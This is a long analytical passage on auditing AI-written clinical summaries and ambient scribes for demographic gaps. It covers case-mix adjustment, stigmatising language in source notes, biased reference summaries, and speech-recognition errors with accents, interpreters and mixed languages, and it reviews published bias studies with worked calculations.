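An indirect method avoids scoring the texts at all. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), researchers had language models rewrite real clinical notes. They then trained software to predict deaths in hospital and readmissions within 30 days, once from the original notes and once from the rewritten ones. If rewriting had removed more useful information for one group, the predictions for that group might have become worse. The researchers compared patients by age, gender and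 ethnicity on two measures. The statistical parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of patients for whom the software predicts the event. The average absolute odds difference is

(|TPR_A − TPR_B| + |FPR_A − FPR_B|) / 2

where TPR is the share of patients with the event whom the software correctly flags, and FPR is the share of patients without it whom the software wrongly flags.

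Neither measure changed significantly. This is weak evidence against omissions, because predicting a death may not require many details. When the researchers used the rewritten notes to assign diagnostic codes, which does require details, performance fell by 4% to 10%. They did not compare groups on that task, even though it showed that information had been lost. The notes were also rephrased, not summarized, and a summary leaves out far more.

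### Case mix

Suppose a model omits an important fact from 10% of its summaries of short records and 40% of its summaries of long ones. These rates are the same for groups A and B, but group B has more long records.

| | Group A | Group B | Omission rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short records | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Long records | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The overall omission rates are

group A: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 40% = 16%

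group B: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 40% = 28%

The raw gap is 12 points, although the gap within each type of record is zero. Case mix accounts for all of it.

Patients in group B have good reason to care about the raw gap. Out of every 1,000 summaries, 280 of theirs lack an important fact, compared with 160 for group A, and a doctor who misses a drug allergy is no less dangerous because the record was long. Someone who wants to know whether the model treats similar records differently needs the adjusted gap, which compares like with like:

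adjusted gap = Σ w_k × (p_B,k − p_A,k)

Here k is a type of record, p_A,k and p_B,k are the two groups' omission rates for that type, and w_k is the weight the auditor gives that type, often its share of all records. In this example the two groups' rates are equal for every type, so the adjusted gap is zero whatever the weights.

Usually both causes are present. If the model omitted a fact from 45% of group B's long records instead of 40%, group B's overall omission rate would be 31% and the raw gap would be 15 points. If the groups are the same size, 40% of all records are long, so the adjusted gap is 0.40 × 5 = 2 points, and case mix accounts for the other 13.

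An adjusted gap of zero does not justify leaving the software unchanged, because a hospital can reduce a gap caused by case mix without making the model treat the groups differently. If a better model halved the omission rate for long records to 20%, the overall rate would be 12% for group A and 16% for group B, and the raw gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 4.

Short records can be harder for a model than long ones. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* reports that GPT-4o's ratings of depression agreed less closely with those of human raters for notes below the median of 1,007 words (a weighted kappa of 0.72) than for longer ones (0.92), perhaps because a short note contains less evidence. Agreement did not differ significantly by age, sex or race. The type of visit can matter too. Dutch doctors interviewed for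 *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) reported that a scribe tended to write poorer summaries of phone calls and follow-up visits. An auditor should measure which records are difficult for the model before deciding what to adjust for.

When there are many such factors, researchers usually adjust for them with a regression instead of a table, which makes it easy to adjust for too much. The invented patient who stopped apixaban had a short entry in her record because her daughter translated only part of what she said. If an auditor compared her summary only with summaries of equally short entries, the result would leave out some of the harm caused by the language barrier.

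### Unequal source texts

Clinicians' notes differ between groups before any model reads them. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched about 13 million notes on 1.5 million patients in the mid-Atlantic United States for language that undermined a patient's credibility. Such language either cast doubt on the patient's honesty ("claims", "insists") or called them a "poor historian", meaning someone who can't give a reliable account of their own illness. They trained a classifier to ignore harmless uses of these words, as when a patient insists on seeing a cardiologist.

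Only 0.82% of the notes contained such language, but the odds were higher for Black patients than for white patients. How much higher depended on the adjustment:

| Adjusted for | Odds for Black patients, relative to white patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.55 |
| Age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter | 1.46 |
| All of these, plus substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and the clinician's role | 1.29 |

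The unadjusted figure best describes the notes that a model will summarise. The fully adjusted figure is a better guide to whether clinicians describe similar patients differently, but it could be too high or too low. Beach and colleagues did not adjust for dementia, a common reason for patients to give unreliable accounts, so dementia could explain some of the remaining difference. If clinicians diagnose substance use disorder more readily in Black patients, adjusting for that diagnosis also hides some of the bias.

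Adjustment can also reveal a gap. Clinicians questioned the competence of Hispanic and white patients in the same share of notes, 0.33%, but after full adjustment the odds were 20% higher for Hispanic patients. The average age was 40 in notes about Hispanic patients and 57 in notes about white patients. Clinicians probably call younger people poor historians less often, which would have hidden the gap before adjustment.

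Even a rate of 0.82% per note can matter, because a chart summary can draw on years of notes. If language that undermines a patient's credibility occurred at random, 1 − 0.9918¹⁰⁰ = 56% of patients with 100 notes would have at least one note containing it. The true share is probably lower, because such notes tend to be about the same patients.

Source texts may also differ in how much they contain. For *Analysis of Race, Sex, and Language Proficiency Disparities in Documented Medical Decisions*, Amiri, Vakil and colleagues (2024) had experts mark every medical decision in 451 discharge summaries from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The experts marked 56,759 decisions in ten categories, including drugs, test results and "defining problem", which covers diagnoses and other conclusions about what is wrong. The patients included 260 recorded as English speakers and 45 recorded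 as non-English speakers.

Dividing Amiri and colleagues' totals by the number of patients gives about 142 documented decisions for each English speaker and about 140 for each of the other patients. Both groups had 55 per patient in the category "defining problem". These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that English speakers had more decisions documented in almost all categories. Among the more common categories, the clearest difference was in advice to patients, with 5.6 decisions per English speaker and 4.2 per other patient, but the paper did not report this difference as significant.

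The significant gaps appeared only within narrow groups of similar patients. Among patients in the coronary care unit with circulatory disease and few other illnesses, 26 English speakers averaged 70 problem-defining decisions and 22 non-English speakers averaged 47. This difference remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. But the overall averages were equal, so non-English speakers outside this subgroup must have had more such decisions than English speakers outside it. By subtraction, the remaining 23 non-English speakers averaged about 62, compared with 54 for the remaining 234 English speakers. Case mix can therefore hide gaps as well as create them, and an auditor who reported only the overall averages or only the significant subgroup would mislead the hospital.

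The other two significant gaps were in overlapping categories of metabolic disease, so they may involve many of the same patients. Amiri and colleagues found no significant gaps by race or sex, but with only 42 Black and 12 Asian patients, they could have missed large gaps by race. Their data also cannot show whether doctors made fewer decisions for some patients or just recorded fewer of them. In either case, a model that summarises the record receives less information.

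### Unequal references

Scoring a model's summaries against clinicians' summaries can hide a quality gap between groups or show one that doesn't exist. Suppose every record contains 20 important facts, and clinicians include 18 of them in reference summaries for English speakers but only 12 for Cantonese speakers. In the table, the first model imitates the clinicians, and the second includes the same number of facts for everyone. The F-score combines the share of the reference's facts that appear in the model's summary with the share of the summary's facts that appear in the reference.

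| Model | Patient's language | Facts in reference | Facts in summary | F-score against reference | Omission rate against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates clinicians | English | 18 | 18 | 100% | 10% |
| Imitates clinicians | Cantonese | 12 | 12 | 100% | 40% |
| Treats groups equally | English | 18 | 18 | 100% | 10% |
| Treats groups equally | Cantonese | 12 | 18 | 80% | 10% |

The first model leaves out four times as many facts for Cantonese speakers, but it gets a perfect score for both groups. The second gets a lower score for Cantonese speakers because their summaries contain six true facts that the clinicians left out. For those summaries the calculation is

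precision = 12/18 = 67%, recall = 12/12 = 100%

F-score = 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 80%

A hospital that chose between the models by their F-scores would pick the one that treats Cantonese speakers worse.

This problem also affects the results of Chen and colleagues, because ROUGE and CheXpert both compare the model's text with the radiologist's. If radiologists wrote more briefly about one group, or mentioned minor findings less often, the scores could differ even if the model's texts were equally good.

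Scoring summaries against the record solves this problem, but the auditor would still need a recording of the visit or an interview with the patient to find facts the doctor never wrote down.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* presents a scale on which raters record separately whether the original note and the summary contain stigmatising language. If only the summary contains it, the model introduced it, but if both do, the model may have passed on the clinician's judgement. An auditor can compare groups on each outcome, since a model that never introduces stigmatising language may still repeat it more often for Black patients.

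Clinician-edited notes are not a neutral standard for wording either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, clinicians added at least one potentially stigmatising term to 7.8% of the sections whose AI drafts had contained none. The study's word list includes some harmless terms, but the additions also included "poor historian", "unreliable" and "nonadherence". A measure of word overlap with such notes would score a model higher for using the same words.

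### How stigmatising language changes models' decisions

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording affects the recommendations of nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote neutral descriptions of four patients, one each with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each description with stigmatising versions. Of the 21 replacements, seven expressed doubt, seven blamed the patient and seven were derogatory. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" was instead described as "insisting" on it. Test results and vital signs stayed the same.

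Each condition had one neutral text and 14 stigmatising ones, and each text appeared with 128 different sets of demographic details, so each model answered 15 × 128 = 1,920 questions per condition. For each question, the model chose one of four treatments. The least intensive scored 0 points, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most intensive 100. For obesity with knee pain, for example, continuing the current plan scored 0, ordering a scan or referring the patient to a surgeon scored 50, and doing both scored 100.

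All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading the stigmatising versions. Altering a single sentence shifted their choices significantly, and altering more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the greatest effect on treatment. The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, possibly because no laboratory test can confirm the illness. The models also rated the patients less favourably on a questionnaire about clinicians' attitudes, which covers topics such as respect and whether the patient is likely to exaggerate.

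Changing the patient's demographic details had a much smaller effect than changing the wording. The comparison is somewhat uneven because some texts contained 21 stigmatising changes. Still, it shows how a model could pass a counterfactual test yet recommend less treatment for Black patients on average. Swapping "Black" for "white" leaves any wording that expresses doubt about the patient in both versions, but in real records such wording is more common for Black patients.

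One weakness of the experiment is that more intensive treatment is not always better. The top-scoring option for sickle cell pain gives four times as much hydromorphone, a strong opioid, as the next option. Another weakness is that some substitutions changed the facts. One replaced the information that a patient has eight to ten pain crises a year with a statement that he is "narcotic dependent" and often in the emergency department, which a model could reasonably treat as new clinical information. Such changes may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it, since the word "insisting" adds no clinical fact to a report of severe pain.

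The results from Huang and colleagues show that a stigmatising phrase in a summary could affect the treatment chosen by another model that reads it. Human readers may react similarly. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which doctors who read stigmatising notes chose less aggressive treatment than doctors who read neutral ones. Huang and colleagues used invented patients and measured treatment choices, so their results don't show how often a summary would repeat a stigmatising phrase from a real record.

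Having a model rewrite the notes in neutral language did not eliminate the shift in its treatment choices. For each condition, Huang and colleagues took the model with the largest shift, gave it definitions of the language to remove, and had it rewrite the notes before choosing a treatment. This worked less well than giving the model more time to reason about the original note, which reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. A hospital that tells its software to summarise in neutral language should therefore check that the doubt is gone from the summaries.

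## Summaries made from recorded consultations: accents, interpreters and mixed languages

An ambient scribe transcribes a recording of the consultation and writes the note from that transcript, so patients whose speech it transcribes badly may get worse notes even if the language model works equally well for every group.

### From sound to note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains how these products work. A microphone in a phone or laptop picks up the voices and any background noise, and the device converts the sound into numbers. Speech recognition software then finds the words that best fit those numbers, relying partly on which words usually occur together. It also groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each voice as the clinician, the patient or someone else. Finally, a language model writes the note from the labelled transcript alone, so it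 cannot check a doubtful word against the recording.

Suppose speech recognition turns "apixaban" into "a pixie band". The language model may repair the error if the patient also mentions a blood thinner. It may instead omit the sentence because it makes no sense, or name the wrong drug. A lost "not" is harder to repair, because the sentence usually still makes sense without it.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) produced errors of this kind by adding background noise to recordings of simulated consultations. One patient could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but the transcript had "three or four steps". Another patient's two hours of intense pain became two days. In a third transcript, the software inserted "I take Metformin", although the patient had not mentioned this diabetes drug.

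A note can also be wrong even when the transcript is accurate. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study with clinicians who use an AI scribe, reports that some drafts attributed the words of relatives or interpreters to the patient, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's.

### Word error rate

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a correct one:

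word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The invented patient who stopped apixaban said "I did not go back to the tablets", which is eight words. Here are two possible transcripts:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
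| I did go back to the tablets | One word missing | 1/8 = 12.5% | Reversed |
| I didn't go back to them tablets | Two words replaced, one missing | 3/8 = 37.5% | Unchanged |

A transcript with a lower word error rate can be more dangerous than one with a higher rate. To check how common this problem is, *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) asked two clinicians to compare 298 patient utterances with faulty transcripts of them and judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate corresponded poorly to their judgements, as did the other automatic measures, including BERTScore. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 79% of the utterances (kappa 0.54), mostly because they differed over whether an error had a minimal effect or none.

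Jiang and colleagues tested how such errors affect the notes. They transcribed 272 simulated consultations with and without added noise, and had the same language model write a structured note from each transcript. GPT-5.2 then scored the notes against a list of facts that physicians had checked. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the number of notes rated unsafe doubled, from 37 (13.6%) to 74 (27.2%). Lost negations explain little of this increase, because the number of consultations with a negation error rose only from 52 to 55. GPT-5.2 may have misjudged individual notes, but it applied the same standard to both sets.

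A group whose word error rate is less than one point higher could therefore still get many more dangerous notes. A gap in word error rate could also overstate the gap in note quality. *Accents Still Confuse AI* found that two versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, made significantly more errors on clinical texts spoken by non-native speakers of English, but that correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. The language model in a scribe might make similar repairs while writing the note. But a model that corrects a transcript by guessing what is plausible could also replace an unusual true statement with a common false one.

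### Accents, speaking styles and speech impairments

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested how one scribe handled different accents, using a counterfactual test in which only the voice changed. They corrected the transcripts of five acted consultations and had speech software read them aloud in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents. Either the patient or the doctor had the accent, and the other speaker had a neutral synthetic voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded the patient's part.

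The scribe wrote notes for 70 consultations, and the researchers counted the omissions, inaccuracies and fabrications in each note. Errors did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). Most errors were omissions, and the median was highest, at 3.0 per note, for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents.

With p-values this high, a very large effect of accent is unlikely. A moderate one is still possible, because 70 consultations leave only five notes for each accent in each role. If notes contain three errors on average and the errors occur at random, the 95% interval for the difference between two accents is

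±1.96 × √(3/5 + 3/5) ≈ ±2.1 errors per note

The scribe could therefore make three errors per note for one accent and almost five for another, and the test would probably miss it.

The transcripts did contain accent-related errors. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a trade-press account of the study, mentions mix-ups between short words, replaced names and missing final sounds that affected negation, as when "can't" becomes "can". Either these errors rarely reached the notes or there were too few notes to show their effect.

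Draper and colleagues also had an actor play patients with five personality types in four scenarios. The extraverted patients' notes had a median of 3.5 errors, compared with 2.0 for the agreeable patients and 1.5 for the conscientious ones. None of the differences were statistically significant, but each median comes from four notes. Even if one type had more errors than another in all four scenarios, a sign test would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125.

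The tests of speech impairments used public recordings that were not medical conversations, so the scribe transcribed them but wrote no notes. It recognised nearly all the words of speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. Accuracy was much lower (p < 0.001) for phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly swaps or drops certain sounds, such as saying "tat" for "cat". Articulation disorders also caused substantial errors. This is the clearest group gap in the study, but without notes it is impossible to say how much of it the language model would have corrected.

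A larger comparison of scribes included accents among several difficulties. Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US military, recorded five visits with actors as patients. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and that 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives average scores out of 50 on a version of the PDQI-9. These scores come from Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a reposted news report.

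| Visit | Difficulty | Clinicians | Scribes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

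The scribes came closest to the clinicians in the two visits with accents, the only visits where the difference was not significant. This doesn't show that accents are harmless, because nobody recorded the same visit with and without an accent. The pharmacy visit may have been easy to summarise. Comparing scribes with clinicians who listened to the same recording partly controls for difficulty, but it also hides any trouble with accents that both have. The published scores are also averages over all 11 scribes, so they could hide a scribe that did badly with accents. The Hospitalist reports that contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

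The result for noise may matter more for some patient groups. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, describe crowded outpatient departments where relatives speak for the patient, staff interrupt and a consultation lasts about two minutes. If one group uses clinics like these more often, its notes could be worse even if the software handled every voice equally well.

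In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, eight interviewed clinicians who used scribes with real patients linked errors in medical terms to accents or unclear audio. They may be right, since real speakers of English as a second language also differ in grammar, vocabulary and hesitations, which Draper and colleagues held constant by using fixed scripts. But a clinician who finds a misspelt drug name after seeing a patient with an accent can't tell whether the scribe would have made the same error with another patient.

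### When an interpreter makes a mistake

An interpreter can change a fact before the recording reaches the software. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, wrote five scripts for visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted them out, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes in August 2025. They then counted how many of the errors affected the notes:

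| Where the interpreter made the error | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Translating the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The totals are 55% and 60%, but with 20 errors the 95% interval around 55% runs from about 34% to 74%. The test also included no notes written by clinicians for comparison. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would have written down the interpreter's version of everything the patient said, so even scribe B's 10 out of 10 may be no worse than an ordinary note. Scribe A did better than that doctor could have in two cases, where it included a symptom the interpreter had left out (a child's wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash), presumably from the Spanish.

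The low numbers for the clinician's words offer only limited reassurance, because a note can match the instructions the clinician gave but misrepresent what the patient was told. In one script, the clinician tells the patient to take two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter says every four. Both scribes wrote "every six hours", so the researchers did not count the error as passed on. The patient could still take too much, and the next clinician would find nothing wrong in the note.

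In another script, the clinician asks about black stools or bright-red blood, but the interpreter asks only about blood. The patient says no, and both scribes wrote that the patient denied having black stools. If this happened to the invented patient on apixaban, her note would rule out the symptom that made her stop taking the drug.

Because Rabotin and colleagues saw only the final notes, not the transcripts, they couldn't tell whether a scribe had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it correctly and then based the note on the English version. Their study also included no visits with accurate interpreting and none without an interpreter, so it does not measure a gap between groups.

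### Switching between languages

Many bilingual patients and doctors switch languages in the middle of a conversation, or even a sentence. *Ambient AI Documentation in Mixed-Language Encounters* tested one AI scribe on 24 re-enacted primary care conversations that mixed English with either Spanish or Mandarin. The median mixed error rate (a version of word error rate for speech in two languages) was 4% for Spanish and English and 9% for Mandarin and English, but the worst results reached 67%. The software often dropped words when speakers switched between Mandarin and English, and it sometimes translated speech instead of transcribing it.

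The two medians may not be strictly comparable, because errors are usually counted by the character in Mandarin and by the word in Spanish. The outliers are a bigger concern, since a hospital that looked only at the median of 9% would miss the patient whose transcript was mostly wrong. The evaluation did not score the notes, so it is unclear whether the dropped words mattered.

Van Linschoten and colleagues studied real consultations in Dutch general practices. Twelve doctors used a scribe in their normal surgeries and reported in interviews that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages or when more people took part in the consultation. These are impressions from a small group, and the study reports no scores by language, but they concern actual notes and are consistent with the dropped words in the re-enacted conversations. The researchers did not invite some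 patients to interviews because of a language barrier, so the patient interviews provide the least evidence about the people most likely to be affected.

### Speech recognition with real patients

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight speech recognisers on 162 recordings of real psychiatric interviews in India, with 110 patients and seven doctors or therapists. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a word error rate of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada, a language of southern India. The researchers did not produce notes from the transcripts.

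They compared groups of speakers using a different recogniser, from the Indian company Sarvam. It made more errors on patients' speech (a median of 57%) than on doctors' (50%). For a scribe this is an unfortunate pattern, because the patient's words contain the history. The recogniser also made more errors for patients without a degree, but much of that gap comes from the language they spoke:

| Language of the interview | Patients without a degree | Patients with a degree | Gap in percentage points |
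|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.9% | 32.8% | −0.9 |
| Hindi | 39.4% | 37.1% | 2.3 |
| Kannada | 54.3% | 48.9% | 5.4 |
| All | 43.2% | 37.6% | 5.6 |

Of the 60 recordings of patients with a degree, 36 were in English, the easiest language for the software, compared with 18 of the other 102. Weighting the three languages by their number of recordings, which adjusts for this difference much as one would adjust for case mix, reduces the gap between the two groups to about 2.2 points.

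Some of the other subgroups are too small to interpret. For example, the 61% error rate for English-speaking patients from western India, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to frequent use of abbreviations, comes from a single recording.

### Groups that remain untested

None of these studies compared the quality of finished notes for real patients who needed an interpreter with that of notes for other patients. The interpreter experiment covered only Spanish. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* evaluated a Singapore hospital's scribe that supports Cantonese, but no consultations in Cantonese took place during the study. A supplier's list of supported languages therefore does not show that the notes are equally good in all of them.

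Draper and colleagues tested speech impairments that usually begin in childhood. They did not test dysarthria (the slurred speech that often follows a stroke), stammering or aphasia, all of which a hospital scribe will encounter in adults. Kuhn lists dysarthria, limited English and under-represented accents among the risks that research on scribes has not yet fully quantified. Kuhn also cites research on home visits in which software transcribed Black patients' speech less accurately than white patients' speech, but that research did not test complete scribes. None of these experiments included Deaf patients who sign, whose words a microphone would pick up only as spoken by the interpreter.

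AI scribes may also write worse notes for children. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human note-takers in 710 real emergency visits. The scribe's notes were similar in quality to the human ones for adults but worse for children. The cause might be children's voices, the presence of a parent or the kinds of illness that bring children to hospital.

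Researchers mostly use actors because recordings of real consultations are rare. Jaiswal and colleagues found 13 collections of conversations between patients and clinicians. Only one, the recordings used by Kumar and colleagues, came from real visits to a clinic or hospital, and it is not public.

### Testing both stages

A test that starts from transcripts can't detect recognition errors. To find out how much each stage contributes to a gap, an auditor can have the language model write two notes for each consultation, one from the software's transcript and one from a transcript that a person has corrected against the recording. Suppose the omission rates are as follows:

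| Source of the note | English speakers | Cantonese speakers speaking English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected transcript | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| Software's transcript | 12% | 20% | 8 points |

About 1 of the 8 points then comes from the summarising stage and the other 7 from speech recognition. A hospital with these results should ask its supplier for a better speech recogniser before working on the language model's instructions.

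Correcting transcripts is slow. Kumar and colleagues estimate that transcribing an hour of audio by hand takes five to eight hours. An audit comparing two groups would need 1,560 consultations from each to detect a rise in omissions from 47% to 52%. If each consultation lasted 15 minutes, the audit would have 780 hours of audio, which would take at least 3,900 hours to transcribe. Correcting a random sample from each group, or checking only the passages about medicines, allergies and the main symptoms, would take less time.

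The auditor also needs information that an audit of written records could do without:

| Field | What to record | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred language | The language the patient wants to use, and the languages actually spoken in the visit | A patient who prefers Cantonese may still have the visit in English, or switch |
| Interpreter use | None, a professional or a relative, and whether in person or by phone | The transcript may contain the interpreter's words instead of the patient's |
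| Accent or dialect | The patient's own description, or where they learned the language | A fluent speaker with a strong accent otherwise counts as an ordinary English speaker |
| Speech impairment | The type and severity | Different impairments affect recognition very differently |
| Retained audio | The recording, with a label for each speaker | Only the recording can show that the patient said "not" |

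Accent is probably the hardest of the five to document consistently. Kumar and colleagues noted each speaker's home region, which is easier to ask about but only a rough guide to accent, since people from the same region can sound very different.

The audio is often the first record to be discarded. Kuhn notes that some products store a recording while others process the sound in real time. A hospital that keeps no audio can check its notes only against the software's own transcript. To check them against the audio, it would need to arrange in advance, with the patients' consent, to keep recordings from enough patients in each group.

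## What tests of other medical text show

Researchers have also looked for demographic differences in other medical text that language models write, such as simplified X-ray reports and treatment advice. Results from tasks that are less like condensing a record are weaker evidence about summaries.

### Simplifying and writing reports

Simplifying a report is close to summarising it, because the model must preserve the content of a source text. Amin, Forman and Davis (2024), in *Even with ChatGPT, race matters*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simplify 750 radiology reports. Each request began "I am a ___ patient", with one of five racial categories from the US census in the blank. GPT-3.5 wrote at a higher reading grade level for white and Asian patients than for Black patients and for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. GPT-4 wrote at a higher level for Asian patients than for American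 Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Pacific Islanders.

Text at a lower reading level is not necessarily worse. In an example from New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), ChatGPT would replace "Kerley B lines" with a remark about extra fluid in the lungs, which most patients would probably prefer. The problem is that the models adjusted the difficulty of the text to the patient's race. Because Amin and colleagues compared only readability, we don't know whether the simpler versions also left out more findings.

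Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, found almost no racial or ethnic differences in discharge instructions written by language models. They used 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. For each encounter, they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 four versions of a table listing the patient's demographics, main diagnosis and HIV control. Only the race or ethnicity differed between versions. They compared the instructions' tone, readability, vocabulary and number of named entities, such as people and places. Only one of the 28 tests they report was significant (p = 0.047), and chance alone would produce one or two.

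The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and colleagues analysed the four versions as separate groups, which lost the advantage of pairing. With 100 texts per group, such a comparison has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.40 standard deviations; with 750 per group, the threshold falls to 0.14. The prompts also differed, since a patient who opens with "I am a Black patient" draws more attention to race than a table entry does. Hanna's table also contained so few clinical facts that the models had little to omit.

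In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the models more freedom by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete a full medical report, from the patient's history to the expected cost. They took descriptions of 200 patients from published case reports and set the race to white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Reviewers found racial bias in how GPT-3.5 restated the patient's information in 16 of the 200 reports, and in its diagnoses in 21. For example, it added a safari trip in South Africa to reports on Black male patients.

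In a summary, the safari would be a fabrication that depended on race. But the prompt, unlike a request for a summary, required GPT-3.5 to make up most of the report. In Rickman's test of care records, models almost never added illnesses, which suggests that they invent much less when they have a full source text. The reviewers belonged to the research team and compared the four versions side by side. They had no count of how often two reports for the same race differed as much.

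The numerical forecasts are stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 predicted a higher cost for the white patient in 59% of comparisons with a Black patient. Yang and colleagues treated thousands of responses as independent, but even if we count each of the 200 patients only once, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 66%. GPT-4's cost forecasts were more balanced, but it still tended to predict longer hospital stays for white patients. All the models in these three studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

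### Summarising research about different age groups

In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested how well models summarise research papers rather than records. Their dataset, DemogSummary, contains 44 systematic reviews, which combine earlier studies of one question, and about 1,200 of those studies. Each review covers adults, children or older adults. Three models summarised the studies' abstracts, and the researchers compared each summary with the review's published abstract.

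Their Demographic Salience Score measures how well a summary preserves terms about age, such as "older adults" or "infancy". It has three parts:

retention = age terms from the published abstract that the summary contains / all age terms in the published abstract

hallucination penalty = age terms in the summary that match none in the published abstract / all age terms in the summary

length penalty = tokens above a set limit / the limit

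With the weights that Aghaebe and colleagues chose, the scaled score is

score = retention − hallucination penalty − length penalty

and any negative result becomes zero. These are the averages when the prompt did not mention an age group:

| Model | Retention: adults | Children | Older adults | Score: adults | Children | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
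| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Longformer | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

All three models dropped the most age terms when the research was about adults, perhaps because they treat an adult as the default patient. However, Aghaebe and colleagues tested for significant differences between models, not between age groups, and each age group had only 14 or 15 reviews on varied subjects. Naming the age group in the prompt did not reliably help, and GPT-4.1 Nano's retention for adults fell from 0.81 to 0.62 when it was named.

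The score also counts a term as a hallucination if it is missing from the published abstract, even if one of the underlying studies used it. For example, one summary of a review about helping young adults stop smoking mentioned prisoners, a detail that may have come from one of the studies. Some of the published hallucination penalties are above 1, which is impossible for a share. A hospital could adapt the retention formula for clinical summaries by replacing age terms with important facts from the record, but it should report omissions and fabrications separately.

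### Inventing patients and care plans

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of fictional American patients, covering 18 conditions, then compared the patients' demographics with US disease statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's descriptions and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study found a 15-point excess for GPT-4. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also overstated the share of the majority sex for each condition.

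In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model chose patients from groups in which it considered the disease "more prevalent", without using any figures. This can produce a large error from a true fact. Suppose that a disease is twice as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population. The group's share of patients is then

2 × 13 / (2 × 13 + 87) = 23%

A model that always wrote about the group with the highest risk would raise that share to 100%.

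A summary involves no such choice, because the patient already exists. The same associations could still affect the summary where the record leaves something open, for instance if the model names a likely diagnosis the doctor did not write down.

In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025), the researchers had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans for one scenario, in which a heart patient insults a nurse who has failed to find a vein. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence, and GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for each of the 96 combinations.

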